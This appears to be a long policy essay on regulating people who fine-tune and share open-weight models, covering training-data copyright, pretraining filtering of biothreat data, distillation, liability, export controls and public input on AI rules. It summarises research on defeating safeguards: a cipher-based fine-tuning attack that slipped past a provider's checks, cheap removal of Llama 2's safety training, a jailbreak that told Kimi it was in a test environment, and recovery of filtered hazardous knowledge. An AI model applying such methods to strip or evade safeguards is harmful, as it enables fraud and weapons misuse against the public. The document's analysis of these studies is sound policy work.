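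The committee objects to an opt-out mainly because it makes authors monitor an industry whose records they cannot see. That is a fair criticism of the EU's system, but a British licensing rule would be hard to enforce against models trained abroad. In November 2025 a London judge ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. On that view, a company can train a model in another country and people in Britain can download it. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. If courts everywhere took the Munich view, anyone who downloaded a model that had memorised a book might have made an illegal copy of it.

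### What permission would cost one person

A collective licence spares people from negotiating with every author. A collecting society signs up many publishers and authors, sells one licence for all their works and shares out the money, as such societies have long done for photocopying. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers a licence in Britain that covers both fine-tuning and large-scale training and protects the buyer against some legal claims. The licence is aimed at organisations, which have to fill in an enquiry form to start, and the page shows no price. Ruth's charity could enquire, but someone without an organisation would struggle to complete the form.

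Individual deals give a rough idea of what licences cost. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train an AI model and would have kept another $2,500. At that rate, 100 books would cost $500,000. If each book has about 130,000 tokens, fine-tuning Ruth's model on all of them once takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10⁷) = 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $1.20 of rented computing. Buying the books might cost $2,000. A hobbyist could therefore comply with a rule that requires buying the books, but a rule that requires a separate training licence at this price would stop almost all hobbyists.

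A person who wants to avoid the problem can use text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of such text. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as older models of similar size trained on unlicensed text, such as Llama 2 7B. But the older models were already well behind the best ones when the study appeared, and the collection lacks material such as a current handbook on British housing law.

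### Training that nobody else sees

Copyright owners can sue a large company and make it hand over its records, which is how authors learned about Anthropic's pirated library. But they have no reason to suspect Ruth, who copies the handbook onto her laptop, trains for a few minutes and never publishes the adapter. This may be illegal whether or not anyone finds out, but a rule that nobody can enforce depends almost entirely on people's willingness to follow it.

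European copyright law increasingly relies on large websites to block illegal uploads. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues that local models undermine this approach, because people can now generate material on their own machines. Hugging Face could remove Ruth's adapter after a complaint, but only if she uploaded it there.

Examining a model doesn't reliably show what someone trained it on. Membership inference tests check whether a model predicts a passage suspiciously well. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that in most settings these tests did little better than guessing whether a passage was in the pretraining data. The tests work better when a model has seen a small set of texts many times, as often happens in fine-tuning at home, but the owner of the texts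 still needs access to the model.

These limits matter less for copyright, because one private adapter costs a publisher very little. The law can therefore concentrate on companies and on people who sell or distribute models. The second aim of data control allows fewer exceptions, because one person with dangerous information could do great harm.

### Removing dangerous text before training

Developers can leave hazardous material out of pretraining so that the model never learns it. If they only train the model to refuse, the knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can often recover it.

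O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and some with filtered text. To filter it, they ran a quick search for documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. This added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats but did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

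The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were substantially more resistant than models protected by methods applied after pretraining, whose protections failed after less than a tenth as much training. But training on all 300 million tokens takes only 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than nine hours on an H100, which would cost about $24. A determined person could afford far more training than that, so the main obstacle would be finding enough relevant text.

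Filtering also protected much less when the model received the missing information in its prompt, so an agent with a web browser may recover some of what the filter removed. The experiment measured knowledge with test questions, which are an imperfect guide to whether a model could help someone cause harm.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reported a smaller effect. Researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its score above chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Its other abilities hardly changed.

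Excluding data from training seems to give the weakest protection in models that learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), then fine-tuned the model on genomes from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help a virus evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a weak result, but the researchers used data that were easy to obtain.

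### Grading biological data by hazard

If filtering works only while the missing data are hard to find, the most dangerous data need protection too. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. The strictest controls would apply to a small part, chiefly data that could teach a model what makes a virus more contagious or more deadly. Approved researchers could analyse those data on secure computers without taking copies away.

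Licensing works best for data that nobody has published yet, because a regulator cannot recall files that thousands of laboratories already hold. It is also easier to enforce than copyright is on home computers, because very few laboratories can produce the most hazardous measurements, and a regulator or funder could require them to control access before they release anything.

Scientists already accept similar rules to protect privacy. To use the restricted records in dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, a researcher needs an official at a recognised institution to sign the application. If access to hazardous data required the same signature, independent researchers would be shut out, however skilled they were. A sponsorship scheme could help by having a university vouch for an outside researcher and supervise the work on its own system.

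Delay would do more harm than paperwork. On 11 January 2020 a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the first genome of the new coronavirus, and within two days Moderna had settled on its vaccine design. A committee that took a month to classify the genome would have held up work on vaccines and tests around the world. The proposal would leave most sequences open, but officials who fear blame may choose a higher level than necessary. They should therefore have short deadlines, and data should stay open if they don't object in time, at least during an outbreak.

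Filtering out data on human viruses also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, a loss Evo 2's developers accepted when they published the model. They could have kept a second, unfiltered version for approved laboratories. Students and small clinics would still have the filtered model, but it would be only slightly weaker for most biology.

### When another model supplies the data

Distillation can bypass both kinds of control. A person without a licence for a set of textbooks can ask a stronger model to explain their contents, then train a weaker model on the answers. Copyright usually protects an author's wording but not the facts, so the person may owe the publishers nothing.

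The company that runs the stronger model may object. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. It is doubtful whether Ruth's letter-writing model competes with ChatGPT, and these terms bind only people who agree to them. Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that weakened Llama 2's refusals, is an early case of training data generated by a stronger model. Stanford researchers produced its 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model in 2023 for less than $500. They released it for non-commercial research only, partly because of OpenAI's terms, but anyone could download the file without opening an OpenAI account and agreeing to those terms.

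Companies can detect large operations, but an individual collecting training data is harder to spot. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One person may need only 1,000 good examples, which could easily pass for a month of ordinary work. People can also avoid company monitoring by running an open model at home, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose licence permits distillation.

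For hazardous knowledge, a closed model's terms of service matter less than its safeguards, which can block a request or alert the company. An open model with its refusals removed has no such safeguards. If one capable open model contains the knowledge, people can use it to teach other models whose developers filtered that knowledge out. Filtering therefore works well only if every developer near the frontier does it before publishing weights.

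Checking a teacher model's outputs for dangerous words won't always reveal what a student model will learn from them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The effect disappeared when the student started from a different original model. Researchers have shown the effect for preferences and general misbehaviour, but not for technical knowledge.

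A teacher model can pass on only what it has learned or can work out. However many times it rewrites a public textbook, it can only guess the result of an experiment it has no data on. New laboratory measurements are therefore the hazardous data most worth restricting, and a rule for them would affect a few laboratories and almost no hobbyists.

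## Who else could be made responsible for what individuals do with models?

Rules on chips and data leave almost every hobbyist unregulated, including the few who mean harm. A government that doesn't want to license everyone could put duties on the companies and people those few depend on. Whether this works depends on what each party with such a duty can see and stop.

Suppose Ruth uploads her adapter to Hugging Face, and Dale, a fraudster, downloads it because it writes like a real housing charity. He trains it further on 500 letters that ask tenants for a "deposit" to stop an eviction, and uploads the result under a harmless-sounding name. Kay, a stranger, connects Dale's model to an email agent and writes to 20,000 tenants. If one in 100 pays £500, she takes £100,000.

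| Party | What it could know | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, which trained Llama | How Llama tends to behave after retraining | The original release |
| A fine-tuning service, if Dale used one | His account and his 500 letters | The training and any later use |
| The cloud company that rents him a chip | His payment details and a few minutes of use | Future rentals |
| Hugging Face | The file, its description and the number of downloads | New downloads |
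| Ruth | What her adapter does | Her own upload |
| Dale | What he trained the model to do | The harmful version |
| Kay | Whom she is writing to and why | The emails |

Dale and Kay know the most, but they want the fraud to happen. Everyone else would have to act on much less information.

### What the companies can see

Meta never learns that Dale exists. Before releasing Llama, it could have tested what happens when the model is retrained on fraudulent letters, but Williams and colleagues doubt that any developer can predict every harmful modification. Warning a developer after release may also achieve little. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard got around the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, starting by telling the model that it was running in a test environment. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but got no reply.

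A fine-tuning service sees much more, because customers send it their training examples. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues showed how to get past such a service. They used OpenAI's service to teach GPT-4 to read and write a cipher, then trained it on harmful requests and answers in that cipher, so no single example looked dangerous. The finished model followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Dale wouldn't need a cipher, because his letters look like ordinary letters about rent and the service can't tell that the eviction is invented.

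The cloud company sees only a very short rental, which know-your-customer checks on large amounts of compute would not cover. Its payment records might help the police find Dale later.

Hugging Face holds the file and could test it. If each test took five minutes on an H100, checking the 900,000 models that Williams and colleagues counted would take 75,000 hours and cost about $205,000 at October's price. Testing whether models refuse dangerous requests would find many whose makers have removed their safeguards, but Dale's model might pass because it might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The company could label the models that fail or ask their users to identify themselves, which would be fairer to researchers than deleting them all.

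The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content. Hosts can become liable if they know about such content and don't remove it promptly, but they have no general duty to look for it. The American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images that a victim reports, but it doesn't cover any model used to produce them.

Removal also works poorly when one site acts alone. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on a site called Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. Many were low-rank adapters like Ruth's, which need as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes of training. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, 404 Media reported that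 users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Ruth could have kept her adapter private, but it wasn't dangerous. If the law held people like her responsible for whatever strangers built on their work, few would share it.

### Where the law could put the duty

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating people who modify models, making upstream developers limit harmful modifications, and relying on other tools such as liability and voluntary guidance.

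Direct regulation could require people like Dale to register, document their changes, test the modified model, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification even if the original developer did nothing. But thousands of people modify models. Many lack the money or knowledge to test a model properly, and those who mean harm won't register.

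One reason to consider it anyway is that a model can be improved cheaply, for example by giving it tools or having it check several answers. In research cited by Williams and colleagues, most such improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same test, although only the second is above the EU's threshold for the most advanced models.

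Duties could also be placed on the developers of the original models, which are a few rich companies. A developer might have to test how modifications change its model, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, or block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute. It might also have to leave a safety margin by treating the model as more capable than its tests suggest, because other people will improve it. Testing and safety margins also work for open-weight models, since the developer applies them before release. Vetting and blocking work only while the developer controls access, and they may encourage companies to store customers' conversations or forbid useful modifications. A company could also evade limits on its own training by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

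Liability and guidance avoid most of these drawbacks. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator predicted, and guidance lets a government try out a rule before making it compulsory. But neither lets a regulator stop a dangerous modification in advance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including modification risks in any law on upstream developers. They would regulate modifiers only if serious harm continued. They suggest then covering only people who modify a model the law already regulates, and who either knowingly weaken its safeguards in a significant way or have some other reason to think the change creates an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

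They suggest treating heavy use of compute as one possible reason for concern, starting at 10% of the threshold for upstream developers. In the EU that might mean 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.9 million of rented chips, so this threshold would cover almost no individuals. The test would also cover anyone who deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals, however little compute they used. That makes it better than the EU's one-third rule, which depends on compute alone.

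Such a law would have two gaps. It wouldn't cover Dale, because an eight-billion-parameter Llama is probably too weak to qualify and he left its refusals alone. The word "knowingly" would also favour people who don't test their models, since fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals without their knowledge. Requiring a short standard test before publication would help, at least for the most capable open models.

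Williams and colleagues are cautious partly because they found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. The deepfake study, which appeared about two months after their paper, gives a stronger reason to act against one kind of modification, but it does not justify duties for everyone who fine-tunes a model.

### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries also regulate people who alter or resell someone else's product. A company that makes a generic drug must show that the drug matches the original, including in active ingredient and strength. In the EU and Britain, a manufacturer that changes an approved drug only has to notify the regulator of a minor change but needs approval for a major one. Someone who modifies a model might similarly have to show that it still passes the original's safety tests.

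Anyone who makes a major modification to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the modification's effect on the whole aircraft. This approach suits adapters well, since an adapter does nothing until someone combines it with a model. But regulators approved the original drug and the original aircraft, whereas most AI models are never approved this way. Aviation rules are also looser for hobbyists. In the United States, people may build their own planes and fly them after an inspection and a period of test flights in a restricted area, but they may not carry paying passengers.

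Chemical suppliers are a closer comparison for companies that provide access to AI. Under EU law, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and report suspicious transactions. Buyers can still fake a legitimate purpose. Before Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, he set up a farming business that let him buy fertiliser for his bomb. The comparison is also weaker for models that people can download, because someone who has a copy can make more for free, whereas a chemical seller can refuse every further sale.

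EU food companies must record who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient. Hugging Face already lets people name the model they started from. If Dale did, an investigator could trace his model through Ruth's adapter to Llama, but he could leave the field blank.

### Testing before release, and safeguards that last

In a staged release, a developer gives more people access over time and watches for problems, as OpenAI did with four successively larger versions of GPT-2. A developer today could start with a hosted service, then let selected outsiders fine-tune the model, and publish the weights last. The fine-tuning stage matters most, because misuse of the hosted version doesn't show what people will do once they can retrain the model. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of its release, according to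 National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That is enough time to find obvious faults but probably not to learn how people would modify the model.

Staging would matter less if safeguards survived retraining, but ordinary ones don't. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

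Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusted the weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat the protection. Testing a safeguard against a fixed list of attacks can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

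Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining is harder to undo, though a determined person may still restore the knowledge. Developers can also put the knowledge in a separate part of the model, which they can then delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) tested this by removing knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a method that tries to erase it after pretraining. But the model had only 254 million parameters, so the result may not hold for a model ten thousand times larger.

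Nothing of this kind would stop Dale. A developer can't remove a model's ability to write persuasive letters without damaging its ability to write honest ones, because both require the same skills.

### Checking who gets access

A developer that hosts its own model can reserve some of its abilities for users it has vetted. National Law Review reports that by July only approved American institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos.

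The protection from verification lasts only until people can download a comparable model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, verification gives defenders about half a year to find and fix weaknesses.

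Companies find it easiest to verify large institutions, so an independent researcher could wait longer than a bank or never get access. Williams and colleagues mention the option of refusing customers who have broken the rules before, which would require a central register. People would need a way to correct mistakes in it, because a wrong entry could shut them out of several companies' models at once.

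### Who pays for the harm

Dale and Kay have committed fraud, and the tenants could sue both, but finding them and getting the money back would be difficult. A claim against Ruth or Meta would probably rest on negligence, so the tenants would have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Ruth did nothing unreasonable, and Meta would argue that Dale and Kay's crimes caused the loss. Someone who advertised a model as free of all safeguards would find it harder to defend a claim, because misuse would have been easier to foresee.

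Williams and colleagues note that victims rarely know enough about how a model works to prove such a case. Courts or legislators could make this easier by presuming that a modifier was responsible unless they could show otherwise. That might suit a company that keeps records, but it would be harsh on a hobbyist who had kept none.

The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and can make a business liable, without proof of negligence, if it substantially modifies a product and the result is defective. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so most hobbyists who give models away should be exempt. The rules would not help the tenants much, because they cover death, injury and damage to property or data, and the tenants lost only money.

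### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Companies published the July 2026 letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while Trump administration officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed it at first. By 2 August, Willison had counted 235 companies in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison says Microsoft led the effort, but Masnick named Nvidia as the organiser.

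The letter claims that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data and prevent a few companies from dominating AI. It concedes that modified versions of a model are "difficult to trace or reverse". In response, it cites the needs of defenders and argues that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. It calls for protections tied to demonstrated harm but does not say who should be responsible for a harmful modification.

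Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exemptions for weaker ones. He admitted that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

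The two sides differ mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's investigation supports the letter on cybersecurity. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* replies that an attacker also needs practical expertise, a laboratory and materials. These requirements are a real obstacle today, but better models could reduce the expertise needed. The answer may therefore differ between fields, which favours testing for particular dangers over setting a single rule for all open models.

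Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. A ban would also be hard to define. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. Hobbyists would face the same uncertainty, since about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, according to National Law Review.

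Many of the participants stood to gain or lose money:

- Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It sells closed models, and The Next Web points out that it had a grievance of its own, because the White House accused Moonshot of distilling its Fable model to build K3.
- Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft sells access to both open and closed ones, as The State of AI explains.
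- Startups want cheap models. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by Y Combinator, which invests in startups, in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.
- Chinese companies can give weights away and earn money from the services around them, a strategy that Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares to Huawei's in telecoms.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that strict rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Mandatory tests could have that effect if they were expensive and covered small developers. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would reduce the risk if somebody other than Anthropic decided which models qualified.

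The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, with each model first passing an independent risk evaluation. Hobbyists would get better American models. But a laboratory that didn't want the protection could ignore the scheme, and the evaluations would protect people from modified models only if the evaluators also fine-tuned each model and tried to remove its safeguards. The institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' secrets.

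The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, argued again for open weights in December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the group's claim that many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs. In July the group had asked the Senate for rules that depend on each company's role, with narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026). That approach would fit the chain from Meta to Kay reasonably well, though the group's members would also gain from fewer rules.

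### Export controls on weights

Governments can also require a licence to export a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring one for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

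On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

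The legal basis is doubtful. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, and customers receive only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review points out that the order covered the models themselves, not particular outputs. It also notes that the department has said potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

In September, Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A government can stop a company before it publishes a model or restrict a service that hosts one, but it can't recall a file from Dale's laptop. According to Just Security, export controls also do little about misuse at home, and Dale may live in the same country as his victims.

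American controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, though China's government might. In July, Chinese officials reportedly talked with Alibaba and other companies about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets a later proposal for export controls as a sign that Beijing wants the power to cut off the supply but isn't cutting it off yet. If it did, hobbyists would lose their main source of new models.

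### When misuse gets through

Since none of these measures would reliably stop Dale, some protection has to work after he has trained his model. Incident reporting could show which models and methods cause harm. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who modify a model report incidents to the developer whose model they modified, and that governments investigate whether harm came from a modified model. Dale won't report himself, but his victims could, and so could Kay's email provider or Hugging Face.

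Aviation shows how to get people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, so the promise of leniency clearly encourages reporting. It is much harder to show how many accidents the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. There is no good evidence yet that reporting AI incidents reduces harm. Reports help only if someone acts on them, and a developer may fail to do so, as when Moonshot did not respond to Mindgard's warning.

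The evidence for some ordinary defences is much better. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Microsoft researchers estimated that requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, reduced the risk of a break-in to business accounts by more than 99%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells such protection, and customers who use it may be more careful in other ways, but the effect is very large. The benefit also doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the message used to steal the password.

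It would not have protected the tenants, who sent the money themselves. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The banks didn't train the model, but they can delay a suspicious payment or close the account that receives it. The rule helps victims and gives both banks a reason to look for fraud. Its effect on the amount of fraud is harder to measure, because banks were already adding other checks.

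Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological weapons by screening requests for dangerous sequences, but screening can fail. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed variants of toxic proteins could also get past screening software. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Suppliers can install such an update within weeks, whatever model the customer used, but a customer can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

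## Who should be consulted, and what would count as consent?

Meta, Hugging Face and the banks could do everything a law might require of them without speaking to Ruth's tenants, and Ruth hasn't asked the tenants anything either. A tenant might want a say because Ruth trained the model on letters about the tenant's debts, or because an agent now writes to the tenant's landlord. The tenant can refuse both, but she can't opt out of a risk she shares with everyone else, that somebody might one day publish a model that helps an amateur make a virus.

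### What one person can refuse

Ruth's 600 letters might concern 200 tenants. She could write to each of them, explain what she wants to do and leave out the letters about anyone who objects. If a tenant later changed her mind, Ruth could delete the letters about her and retrain the adapter in two minutes. The tenants' consent is separate from copyright permission, because a tenant has an interest in the facts of her own life no matter who owns the copyright.

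It is harder to make sure people consent freely. A tenant facing eviction may agree because she fears losing the charity's help. Ruth could ask a colleague who isn't handling the case to request consent and explain that refusing won't affect the help the tenant gets.

A company that trains on trillions of tokens can't write to everyone whose data it uses. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe participation as a ladder: people first need enough information to decide, then the freedom to refuse, and only then can they have real control. They argue that terms of service can't provide this, although companies often have no other way of asking. For example, someone who accepted a forum's terms in 2012 could hardly have agreed to let their posts train a chatbot that didn't exist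 yet.

Individual consent can also work for people who meet a system under test. The agent's first email could tell a landlord that a machine wrote it and offer him a human to deal with instead. Notice alone isn't consent, but the offer lets him refuse the test, and Ruth can continue it with the other landlords. The people Tay insulted and Kilcher's bots deceived didn't have that choice.

A shared risk is different because individuals can't opt out of it. Among millions of people, someone would almost certainly refuse, so requiring unanimous consent would block almost everything, including releases that would save lives. The people who lost those benefits wouldn't have agreed to lose them either.

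"Public consent" is a loose name for a fair collective decision. A public needs a procedure whose result also binds the people who disagree. A citizen who loses a vote has not consented to the outcome and has at most accepted the procedure. Children, foreigners and future generations have usually not accepted even the procedure.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.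 The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that the training method couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.74, just above the cut-off of about 0.72. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.38 and the statement fails. It fails even if the first group is twice as large as the second, in which case 77% of all participants agree.

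The formula gives a large minority something close to a veto, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) overlooks when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only groups that are big and distinct enough for the software to find. If 20 blind participants had wanted something that everyone else thought pointless, they would have been outnumbered within the two larger groups. The participants did back a rule about adapting to people with disabilities, a subject that Anthropic's own rules did not specifically cover.

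Huang and colleagues then trained two versions of one model, which differed only in whether the rules came from the public or from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The versions did equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. Its answers also matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The weaker match is not a failure, because the participants had asked for impartiality.

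Both were research models. Claude 3, a commercial model from March 2024, has one new principle that Anthropic's documentation credits to the project. Anthropic chose the principle, which is about respect for disability rights.

In 2023, OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views. The grants paid for prototypes and did not commit the company to acting on the views collected. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more direct attempt. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. They differed most on political and sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories.

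The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules, on prompts that OpenAI picked. Participants all read English, and they judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI acknowledges these limits, and also that it never asked the participants whether its proposed changes to the rules reflected what they meant. Its internal reviewers adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

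### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Surveys record what people think before they have learned much about a subject. A citizens' assembly brings randomly chosen people together to hear from experts and debate before they decide. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes one in Washington state, where 29 residents met over three weekends and received $500 each. They wrote proposals for the county government's own use of AI, each of which needed 80% support to pass.

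The assembly passed 35 recommendations, including that humans should always make final decisions and that staff should disclose when AI has answered a resident's email. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 people voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing. County council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law.

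The organisers also controlled the agenda. Some participants wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own tools. The participants wrote their environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

Deliberative polls are larger and usually take place online. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on 503 people in the United States and India who discussed AI agents in November 2025, in a project with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Ruth's agent could follow that rule, and checking its 40 weekly emails at a minute each would take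 her 40 minutes a week.

A month earlier, the same laboratory held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The poll also had control groups, which help to separate the effect of deliberation from that of changes in the news. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

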